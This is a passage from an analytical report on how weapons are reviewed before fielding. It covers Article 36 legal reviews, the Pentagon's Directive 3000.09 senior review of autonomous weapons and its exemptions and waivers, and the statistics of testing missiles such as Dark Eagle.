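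Lawand argues that if reviewers find a weapon unlawful, the state should halt the project as a matter of law. Several governments have kept more discretion. In Norway, the minister or the Chief of Defence may set aside the reviewers' findings, although the findings are influential in practice. In Germany, the legal assessment is binding unless overruled.

Outright refusals are probably rare, but formal records would undercount them. Dutch reviewers warn a weapon's sponsor early if they are likely to reject it, and the sponsor can then withdraw the request or propose something else. Most Dutch reviews end in approval with conditions, which go into operating instructions or orders from the Chief of Defence. American reviewers generally cannot impose such conditions themselves, but they can advise that a weapon needs special training or rules of engagement, which other officials then have to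 write.

### How many states review, and what they publish

Fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, according to the best available count. Buchan takes this figure from The Strategist's 2019 article *Keeping up with conflict*, so it may be out of date, and other states may conduct reviews without disclosing them. Two of the countries counted, the United States and Israel, are not parties to the protocol. That leaves at most 17 of more than 170 parties, or about one in ten, that are known to conduct the reviews Article 36 requires. Some of the other parties make no weapons, but they must still review any new ones they buy.

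Even fewer states publish anything about their reviews. By 2006 only six had given the ICRC the documents that set up their review procedures. Parties to the protocol can ask one another about procedures, but no state has to disclose what its reviewers concluded about a weapon. The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, points out that no international body checks whether states comply and that there is no agreed standard for reviews.

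Sweden lets the public request reviewers' decisions unless they are classified. Whether the public can see American reviews is less clear. Lawand, citing a 2001 presentation by an Army lawyer, reports that most were unclassified and open to freedom-of-information requests. Boulanin and Verbruggen, writing 11 years after Lawand, report that the records are classified. In most countries, then, outsiders can learn how a review is supposed to work but cannot check whether the lawyers did it well.

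### What autonomy does to the method

With most weapons, a reviewer can leave much of the legal judgement to the commander who will later choose the target. But the commander who activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) therefore argues that the commander must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The reviewer has to determine whether any commander could realistically make that judgement.

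The outcome of a review depends on where the weapon will be used. On the open sea, few civilians would be near the targets of a drone that hunts military radars, such as Israel's Harpy. In a city, the same kind of radar might stand on the roof of an apartment block, and families might return home after the drone has taken off. A reviewer could approve the drone for naval warfare and forbid its use over towns. Targets that are military only because of how they are being used, such as a civilian truck carrying ammunition, are harder still, because a drone's sensors may not detect the ammunition.

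Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle armed with a machine gun. In tests, it distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn these results into a checklist for commanders. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting in Sydney stressed that users and their legal advisers need to know the conditions under which reviewers approved a weapon.

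An Article 36 review assumes that the reviewer can predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable before anyone can review it properly. Buchan warns that if engineers cannot explain why a system performs well in tests, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement".

Article 36 requires a finding on whether the weapon's use would be lawful. Enough realistic trials could support that finding even if no engineer can explain each decision the software makes, though how many are enough is a statistical question. Explanation matters more when conditions differ from those in the trials. For example, an enemy might alter the appearance of a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan's remedies for an unpredictable system include using it only for defence, confining it to stable surroundings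 or keeping it under direct human control. If none of these is enough, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

### Reviewing the same weapon again

A software update can change which targets an autonomous weapon attacks, so one review may not be enough for the weapon's lifetime. In a paper published in October 2025 and updated in 2026, the ICRC calls for a new review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets, including changes that come about through machine learning.

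Buchan would also require a new review after a material change, but rejects the idea that lawyers must review AI weapons continuously. A change would be material if it let software that defends a state's own computer networks pursue an attacker into enemy networks, but not if it only made a drone lighter to save fuel.

Australia's revised guide of April 2024 extends reviews of autonomous weapons from the first concept through their years in service. The *AWS Legal Review Series*, from the Lieber Institute at the American military academy at West Point, similarly sets out three stages. Lawyers first tell the designers what the law requires, then determine whether the finished weapon is lawful, and afterwards monitor it while it is in use. In April 2024, the Australian military also hosted a second expert meeting in Sydney, with participants from eight states (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues,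 *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2024).

The debate has since shifted to what should trigger each further review. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) draws on experience with cyber weapons, which also evolve, to help determine when a learning system needs one. Damian Copeland, the Australian lawyer who chaired the Sydney meetings, also wants legal review to start earlier. Australian Defence Magazine describes a proposal called Lawful by Design, which would provide legal advice before engineers make design choices that are expensive to undo.

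Repeated review takes staff that most states do not have. Sweden's reviewers were handling two or three weapons a year in 2017. A single drone with monthly updates would add 12 reviews a year if each update needed a full review. A threshold such as "material change" is meant to prevent this, but it is hard to apply to machine learning. Retraining may alter millions of numbers in the software and barely change its behaviour, while a small adjustment may cause a new kind of mistake, so someone has to test each new version to find out whether it needs a review.

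A state can make legal review easier by forbidding the weapon to learn in the field, so that its software changes only when engineers release a new version. It could then run the same tests on every version and send the lawyers only the versions that behave differently. If the weapon keeps learning on its own, its behaviour can change without a new release, so the state has no release date to use for scheduling a review.

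States may also have to review a weapon again when the law changes. A treaty on autonomous weapons would require the states that joined it to review weapons they had already approved. In June, the ICRC (2026) urged states to use that year's conference in Geneva to begin negotiating such a treaty.

### How a hypersonic missile would fare

Suppose a state asks its lawyers to review a conventional boost-glide missile that lands within ten metres of its aim point and is meant for attacks on air-defence sites and command posts. No treaty in force specifically bans such missiles. The warhead wounds by blast and fragments, as bombs and shells do, so it adds no new form of suffering. Its crew can direct it at a single military target, and one conventional explosion will not normally do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. The lawyers might advise against firing it at targets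 in crowded cities unless the military gain is large, and with that condition it would normally pass.

The missile could still make a war between nuclear powers more likely. An enemy might mistake it for a nuclear weapon, or might strike first for fear of losing its command posts. Article 36 does not oblige the lawyers to consider either danger, because it requires a legal assessment but, as Buchan notes, no ethical or policy review. The United Nations Charter forbids aggression with any weapon, so it gives no reason to reject this missile in particular. Better accuracy would only strengthen the legal case for the missile.

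The risk of nuclear retaliation might persuade a commander that a particular missile strike would be disproportionate, but it is much less likely to keep the missile out of service. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. The ICRC says attackers must count indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable, without any limit of time or distance, and nuclear retaliation would harm civilians on an enormous scale. But that harm would follow from the enemy's decision, in a crisis whose details nobody can know when lawyers review the missile. Reviewers also judge a weapon by its normal use, and most of the expected strikes would not carry this risk.

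Some states look beyond the law, which is more than Article 36 requires. The Dutch process covers general policy considerations and possible bad publicity, and Norwegian reviewers may consider ethical concerns. As Boulanin and Verbruggen describe them, neither state's procedure calls for an assessment of crises or arms races.

Lawyers have to consider a strategic danger once states have addressed it in a treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Dark Eagle's reported range falls within those limits. Before the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, American lawyers would have had to decide whether its definitions, written for ballistic and cruise missiles, also covered a glider.

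## The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons

For most American weapons, the main formal checks before fielding are legal review and testing. *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also requires a senior review for some autonomous weapons, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) in November 2012, after a working group led by Scharre (2023) had drafted it. A 2017 amendment only corrected titles and references, so the first real revision came on 25 January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version ran to 24 pages instead of 15 and added a flowchart and an advisory working group, but put no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The revision mainly turned a vague process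 into one that officials could follow.

The directive does not ban any kind of weapon, and only determines which weapons need extra approval. According to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believe that it bans certain kinds.

### Which weapons need senior review

The directive covers armed autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It leaves out mines, unguided munitions, munitions an operator guides by hand, unarmed vehicles and cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said other policies already governed cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, probably including software that only recommends targets to people.

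A weapon within the directive's scope needs senior review unless an earlier approval already covers it or it meets one of these descriptions:

- It is semi-autonomous, and the Pentagon does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode.
- It is operator-supervised, attacks only materiel (equipment rather than people), and defends a base with people on it, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against "time-critical or saturation attacks".
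- It is operator-supervised, attacks only materiel, and defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels.
- It uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance by disabling electronics.

Exempt weapons still need a legal review and realistic testing.

The exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon, so the same machine could be exempt in one role and need approval in another. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who determines whether a weapon needs senior review. The directive partly resolves this by requiring the armed service or agency developing the weapon to submit it if approval is required. The service or agency can ask the working group for advice. Pentagon purchasing rules must also require someone to document each exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. In practice, a service is the first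 to judge whether its own weapon needs review, and the directive does not require anyone to publish the result.

Once a weapon is in service, commanders may not modify it or use it outside its exemption without specific approval. If the Altius drone entered service as a semi-autonomous weapon, for example, a commander would need that approval before letting it strike without an operator's consent.

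### Three weapons on the flowchart

The Phalanx would be exempt from the senior review if the US Navy proposed it today. In automatic mode the gun is an autonomous weapon, but its crew can stop it, its targets are equipment, and it defends a ship with sailors aboard, who have very little time to respond to a missile attack. It would lose the exemption if the Navy meant it to shoot at people or removed the crew's means of stopping it.

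A Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably be exempt on the same grounds, even though Patriots killed three British and American airmen in 2003 while trying to defend against missiles. Restricting the exemption to materiel would not have saved them, because an aircraft is equipment even with a crew inside. There is still a reasonable case for the exemption, because navies and armies have used such defences for decades and a crew that must approve every shot may be too slow to survive. But the exemption applies when operators have the least time to notice the system's mistakes.

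A loitering munition that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks whichever it finds meets none of the exemptions. It would need senior review even if an operator could call off each attack, because the exemptions for operator-supervised weapons cover only defence. Its sponsor could not have it classed as semi-autonomous by having the operator "select" every radar of a certain model before launch, because the directive does not count a type of target as a specific target group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats this rule as only implied by the definition's examples, but the directive states it explicitly. The directive is less clear about a genuine group that breaks up before the weapon arrives, like the scattered tanks in the same article.

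Homing missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on procedures that make it likely the seeker will find only targets an operator has selected. A missile whose seeker switches on for the last ten seconds, over a patch of sea with one warship in it, qualifies. If the same seeker could search 100 kilometres of coast for two hours, the operator could hardly know what it would find. The directive doesn't specify how large an area or how long a search would make the missile autonomous.

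Under this directive, a hypersonic missile aimed at the fixed coordinates of a command post needs no senior review. An operator has selected the target and the guidance system only has to get the warhead there, so the missile is at most semi-autonomous. The flowchart does not include speed, range, flight time or the chance that an enemy will mistake the warhead for a nuclear one. As a result, a slow drone that chooses which truck to hit gets more attention from the Pentagon's leaders than a Mach 5 missile aimed at a nuclear power's headquarters. If engineers gave the missile a seeker that could pick out any ship of a certain class, the seeker would trigger senior review.

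The directive takes speed into account only for defensive weapons, which may be exempt from senior review if they are operator-supervised and built to stop time-critical attacks. An incoming hypersonic missile is an obvious example of such an attack, so a system built to shoot it down could qualify. The directive can therefore let both the missile and the automatic defence against it reach units without senior review.

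### Who approves, and what they must find

The service or agency sends its request to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy. That official and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior American officer, take part in both approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding. The third approver is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees weapons purchases, before fielding. All three must agree for the weapon to proceed.

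In a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B, the decision to begin engineering the weapon for production. In a smaller one, it starts after an early design review. The second approval applies however the Pentagon bought the weapon, so a service can't avoid it by calling the weapon a prototype and sending it to a combat unit. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding.

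The approvers have to verify these points:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Controls, training and procedures have demonstrably allowed it |
| Time and area | The weapon will keep to the limits its users intend, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate finding |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate finding |
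| Failures and tampering | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone will monitor for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review of the weapon |

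The approvers mostly check designs and plans at the first stage and results at the second. Oddly, the checks before fielding have no separate entry for limits on time and area, although officials could by then find out whether the finished weapon keeps to them. The directive's general policy does require tests to give "sufficient confidence" that it will, but the directive does not define that confidence as a number. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still completing the mission, so the three officials have to decide what is acceptable.

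None of these findings covers how a rival state is likely to react or whether the United States should have the weapon. The working group that supports the approvers must help them consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests". Its members include strategists from the Joint Staff, so someone may well raise the danger of escalation, but nobody has to reach a conclusion about it. The group also includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists, but all its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel. Unlike Sweden's legal reviewers, every senior reviewer works for the department that is seeking the weapon.

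Reviewers must find that any AI in the weapon is consistent with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a 2022 plan that the Pentagon has not finished carrying out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The division responsible had filled three of its ten posts, and its working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The GAO's findings suggest that reviewers may lack some of the guidance and expert help the directive assumes they have. However, an unfinished plan doesn't make a particular weapon unsafe, and the ethical principles behind the plan have been in force since 2020.

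An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures become substantially different from those officials approved. Deciding what counts as substantial is difficult, just as it is for lawyers deciding which updates are material. The directive goes further than most legal procedures by naming changes outside the weapon. A drone approved for the desert might need another review before use in a city, even if its software had not changed.

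### What "human judgment" requires

Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon under the directive, even if it is exempt from senior review, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this standard concerns broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person does not have to approve each strike. A commander could let the radar-hunting munition attack a radar that no person had seen, and still exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the search area, limiting the search to an hour and checking for civilians nearby.

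A Pentagon official gave a different account in June 2026, saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. "In the loop" usually means that a person selects or approves the targets, and the directive does not require this for autonomous weapons. The official may have meant only that a person decides to activate the weapon, which is a much weaker assurance.

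The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper, the US government called it a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. This is a fair point, since requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out the Phalanx's automatic mode, but a rule that allowed that mode might be far too loose for a drone hunting people in a town.

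Critics object that the term has no formal or agreed definition. Just Security makes this complaint but finds rival phrases such as "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous. Courts also apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", but their published judgments clarify over time what those standards require. The Pentagon does not publish its senior reviews, so outsiders can't learn from past decisions how much judgment officials have accepted as appropriate, or whether they have applied the standard consistently.

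The directive does give the standard some practical content by requiring that operators have controls they can readily understand, feedback on what the weapon is doing, and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. The Pentagon's AI principles also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. That is difficult for a drone valued mainly because it can keep attacking after jamming cuts its radio link. An operator could not send it a stop order, so the reviewers would have to decide whether it would reliably stop itself.

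### Waivers, and what Congress hears about them

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the four approving officials may request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. It also doesn't prevent an approver who wants the weapon from requesting a waiver after a colleague has objected.

A waiver removes the requirement for senior approval and the findings that go with it. Other parts of the directive and other Pentagon policies still require testing and legal review. A weapon with a waiver could therefore be used in war before senior officials had considered whether it left enough room for human judgment.

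Until recently, the Pentagon had no specific legal duty to tell Congress about these waivers. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA, created one. The defence secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress in writing within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex, and the section does not require its publication. The duty will also cover waivers under any directive that replaces the present one.

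Because the notice comes after the waiver, the weapon may have been in combat for weeks before the committees hear of it. They can then ask questions or restrict funding, but section 1061 gives them no power to stop a waiver. The section also does not cover exemptions. If a revised directive exempted more weapons from senior review, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers and send fewer notices, even as more autonomous weapons reached units without senior approval.

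The earlier defence act for fiscal 2025 fills part of this gap. It requires the Pentagon to report to the committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 added legal reviews to what the report must cover.

### The record so far

There is no public record of any weapon passing, failing or skipping senior review. In 2019, seven years after the first directive, the Congressional Research Service reported that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the process. Human Rights Watch reports that when campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* found that the department was still sharing little information in June 2026.

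This silence has several possible explanations. The Pentagon may have held reviews in secret. It may have had nothing to review, because its autonomous weapons were defences exempt from review and its attack drones were only semi-autonomous. The services may also have avoided proposing weapons that needed review, particularly if their staff shared the mistaken belief that the directive was a ban. In that case the directive would have restrained the armed forces without officials rejecting a single proposal. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so it is a guess to say either that the review works well or that it is an empty formality.

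Just Security infers from the directive that the American military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and notes that no report has contradicted this. The inference is weak, because the directive allows such weapons once the right officials approve them, and the Pentagon does not disclose those approvals. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is doing so. Just Security mentions that Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce such a weapon. If the jet skis were to choose their own targets in an attack, they would need senior review, but the public might never hear about it.

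### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also demands rigorous testing and AI that people can monitor and correct. It does not mention senior review, the exemptions or the human judgment standard, so the Pentagon could cite it to support either a faster or a stricter review.

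Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, suspected the result would be weaker safeguards. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire on American troops, and what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. He also asked whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing such weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

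Gallego's most unusual question was whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the ally would expel American forces or close its airspace to them. He offered no example of an enemy attempting this. The present directive requires protection against tampering, and approvers must consider what an unintended attack could lead to, but they do not have to assess the loss of a base. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS interviewed him before the deadline, about a week after he sent the letter.

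Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military would want reliable weapons in any case, and that Congress could use the moment to protect human judgment by law. The Senate's defence bill would put parts of the directive's testing rules into law. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said that a policy on this technology could be out of date in six months, which is an argument for the yearly reviews. But a drone can take years to develop, so if the rules are revised often, its makers might have to meet different ones at the end than at the start.

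Outside experts have focused on the directive's definitions, which became a public issue in early 2026. The Arms Control Association reports that in February and March the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The two sides were arguing over "fully autonomous weapons", a term that people use in different ways.

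Just Security proposes keeping the present categories but making them more precise. It recommends that the Pentagon explain how closely an operator must define a target group, so that commanders know what a swarm may do when its targets scatter. It also recommends that the directive cover "agentic warfare", a term the company Scale AI uses for AI that plans and carries out several steps of an operation. The current text makes it hard to tell whether such software is part of a weapon.

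CSIS considers this the main problem, and proposes extending the definition to software that selects targets and directs weapons without human intervention. For example, a program might assign targets to a hundred drones, each of which attacks only the target it receives. An official looking at a single drone might call it semi-autonomous, although no human chose its target. Under the wider definition, the program would be an autonomous weapon and would need senior review unless it was exempt.

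The CSIS paper is less clear about software that only recommends targets. Its proposed definition would exclude such software, because a person still has to act on the recommendation. But it also says that the directive would cover any military AI agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include it. The broader reading would bring in much of the targeting software already in use, and three very senior officials could hardly examine all of it. The paper does not aim to slow the adoption of autonomy, and it urges the Pentagon to begin experimenting with autonomous systems at once, on the grounds that Russia is learning from each engagement in Ukraine.

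Neither proposal would change the exemption for defensive weapons or the power to waive the review, and neither would make speed a reason for senior review. A hypersonic missile aimed at fixed coordinates would remain exempt under both.

News coverage up to early December 2026, three months after the deadline, does not mention a revised directive. Even *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a 2 December report on the military's planned command, does not mention one. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without publicising it. A law passed for fiscal 2024 requires it to explain any change to the defence committees within 30 days, but not to the public. The Pentagon did release the 2012 and 2023 versions, and the 2023 version is still the latest publicly known.

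## What testing can show before a weapon is fielded

Lawyers, senior officials and commanders all depend on test results when they judge a new weapon. Directive 3000.09 requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in an autonomous weapon, but it does not state a number. Statistical methods can provide a number, because the number of trials limits how much confidence the results justify. Expensive missiles are usually tested too few times to justify much confidence.

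### How many trials it takes

Suppose a weapon fails in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that it succeeds in n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A missile that fails one time in ten would still get through eight flights without a failure 43% of the time, so eight clean flights are weak evidence that it does any better than that. By convention, testers rule out a failure rate only if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95% upper bound, comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

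p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the upper bound, but the trials alone can't show that. One failure in eight flights raises the bound from 31% to 47%. If one failure occurs, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000.

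Testers can fire 3,000 rifle rounds in a few days. Each Dark Eagle costs an estimated $40 million, so 3,000 test flights would cost $120 billion. The Navy programme that supplies the missile aims to make 12 a year, and GAO found its output well below that. Even at 12 a year, building 3,000 missiles would take 250 years.

Programmes make decisions based on very few flights. The US Air Force plans five flight tests of HACM, a hypersonic cruise missile it is developing. Programme officials told GAO that at least the first three are critical to deciding whether to begin rapid fielding and buy the missile in fiscal year 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026). Even if all three went perfectly, the flights alone could not rule out a failure rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Ground tests of motors, electronics and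 other parts can justify more confidence, provided the parts work together in flight as they did separately on the ground.

### Why the sum is harder for autonomous weapons

Testers can fly the same autonomous drone many times with an inert warhead, an advantage over missiles. Ten drones making ten passes a day would complete 3,000 trials in a month. But the formula holds only if the trials are a fair sample of how soldiers will use the weapon in war. If testers fly 500 passes over each of the same six trucks in the same weather, they learn only how the drone performs against those trucks in those conditions.

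Varying the conditions across a fixed number of trials leaves less evidence about each condition. Day and night, three kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather make 24 combinations, so 3,000 trials would give each one 125. If all 125 trials in a combination succeed, the failure rate there could still be 2.4%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every combination would take about 72,000 trials. Even that many wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in smoke if nobody thought to test in smoke.

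An acceptable failure rate also depends on how often the weapon has a chance to fail. If testers had flown 3,000 friendly aircraft past a Patriot battery without a false alarm, they still could not have ruled out about 41 false alarms over the 41,000 sorties of the Iraq war. To get the expected number below one, they would have needed about 123,000 passes without a false alarm.

These calculations assume a constant failure rate. That is reasonable for a rocket motor, because an enemy can't make it fail more often by studying it. But once an enemy finds a paint scheme or decoy that fools recognition software, they can use it every time, and an error that was one in a thousand in tests becomes routine. Testers can ask a team to play the enemy and look for such tricks. If a skilled team searches for months and finds none, that is useful evidence, but testers can't calculate a failure rate from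 it.

Software updates also reduce the value of old results. If engineers release a new version every month and can't show that earlier results still apply, they need about 100 clean trials a day just to keep the bound at 1 in 1,000. Running recorded footage through each new version is much cheaper. It catches mistakes in situations the cameras have already recorded, but a new version may make new mistakes in situations they haven't.

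A state also cannot test how its weapon will interact with an enemy's actual automated systems, though testers can build a stand-in from intelligence reports. They can check how their own weapon responds, for instance by jamming a drone in many different ways to confirm that it never fires in response. That would remove one route to escalation too fast for people to stop, but it would not show how the enemy's systems would react if the drone did something else unexpected.

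### What simulation adds

Simulation lets testers try cases that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage, such as a missile flying through a defended city's airspace or a drone meeting a crowd. They can also look for the conditions in which the simulated weapon performs worst, then run real trials in those conditions. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies to require repeated rounds of testing with "digital twins", detailed computer models of a weapon that engineers update with data from the real one.

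A million simulated flights without a failure would put the upper bound on the failure rate at three in a million, but only for the simulated missile. If the programmers left out a way in which the real missile can fail, no number of simulated flights will reveal it. Testers have to compare the simulation with real flights to find such gaps, but they turned to simulation because real flights were scarce.

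The Congressional Budget Office, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, considers extensive flight testing of hypersonic missiles necessary to learn how to protect their electronics, how their materials perform and how air flows around them at sustained temperatures of up to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,650 Celsius). DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, which the Pentagon's operational test office issued in March 2026, recommends building long flight corridors over land with places for missiles to hit. Testers could then measure the damage to realistic targets and check their simulations against it.

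Simulations of autonomous weapons have a similar weakness. Their images may be cleaner than those from a muddy camera, and the simulated enemy uses only tactics the programmers thought of. Simulations are therefore better at finding faults than at showing that none are left.

### Dark Eagle's flights

Dark Eagle shows how these limits affect a real programme. The table lists its main publicly known launch attempts. Information on the cancelled launch of March 2023 comes from an earlier Congressional Research Service paper, and details of the December 2024 flight come from the Congressional Research Service (2025).

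| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Booster failed, so the glider never separated |
| June 2022 | Test of the whole missile failed |
| March 2023 | Cancelled before launch |
| September 2023 | Cancelled after pre-flight checks |
| June 2024 | Success: more than 2,000 miles from a stand in Hawaii to the Marshall Islands |
| December 2024 | Success from Florida, with the Army's own launcher and control centre |
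| March 2026 | Success from Florida |

If only the three successes count, because engineers fixed the earlier faults, the failure rate could still be as high as 63%. Counting all five launches raises that to 81%. The Navy's flights of the same missile for its own programme also add evidence. But even after eight flights without a failure, one for each missile in a battery, the failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

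The missile has to damage its target as well as reach it. DOT&E reported in March 2026 that the Navy's early flight and rocket-sled tests in fiscal year 2024 used no realistic targets, and so gave no direct evidence of what the weapon destroys. Planners use software to calculate how many missiles to fire at a target. Without good data on the damage each one does, they may fire more than necessary, or too few to knock out a command post. DOT&E had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier, as TWZ reported in *Pentagon Still Unsure About Lethality Of Dark Eagle Hypersonic Missile*.

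The Army had also not evaluated how the missile, its launcher and its control centre would cope with a combined attack by weapons, jamming and hacking. It planned to test this between late 2025 and March 2027. For the missile itself, it was relying on the Navy's simulations, component tests and "hardware-in-the-loop" trials, in which engineers connect real parts to a simulated flight. DOT&E advised the Army to make sure that the simulations had been validated.

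The Army also submitted the overall test strategy late, in August 2025, two years after putting Dark Eagle on a rapid fielding track. DOT&E approved it that October. The successful December 2024 flight didn't need a DOT&E-approved plan because it was not an operational test.

The Army went ahead with fielding in the meantime. It activated the first battery in December 2025 without its eight missiles, according to Sandboxx's *Military still faces delays in its hypersonic weapon programs*. The Army awarded the production contract five days after the March 2026 flight. A first operational assessment was due to begin between July and September, but DOT&E's report on it will be classified. The general in charge declared the battery fully fielded before the operational tests ended.

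The Army also learns little about later missiles from test flights unless the factory builds them the same way. Breaking Defense reports that GAO blamed the second battery's delay on "missing, inconsistent, and unclear work standards for missile production". That battery is also due to include a missile with minor modifications, which had not been flight-tested as of January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*. The Army expected to test it by the end of March, so the flight on 26 March may have been that test, but the Pentagon's announcement did not mention any modification. The schedule for testing the third battery's missile may be even tighter, because the Army plans to field it before the Navy does and officials were worried about having time to test it.

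### The office that checks the tests

The armed services run most operational tests themselves. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, an abbreviation also used for the director's office) approves the test plans for the main programmes, judges the results, and reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. DOT&E cannot veto a weapon, so its influence depends on having enough expertise to find problems and on others reading its reports.

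Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. Senator Warren's office (2026) recalled in a letter to the Pentagon that M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and that an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, had failed its tests. Congress made the office separate so that the people promoting a weapon would not be the only ones judging it. But the defence secretary still controls its staff, as became clear in 2025.

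On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, with no more than one senior executive. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. He put in charge an official who had been the Navy's deputy for testing until then. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, but the posts listed in the appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. The same appendix shows a partial recovery to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group had gone from 19 posts to five.

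The memo justified the changes by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. It also said the changes would save more than $300 million a year. That figure is hard to reconcile with the office's budget for fiscal year 2025, which was $349 million, because $300 million is 86% of it. Congress instead provided $336 million for 2026.

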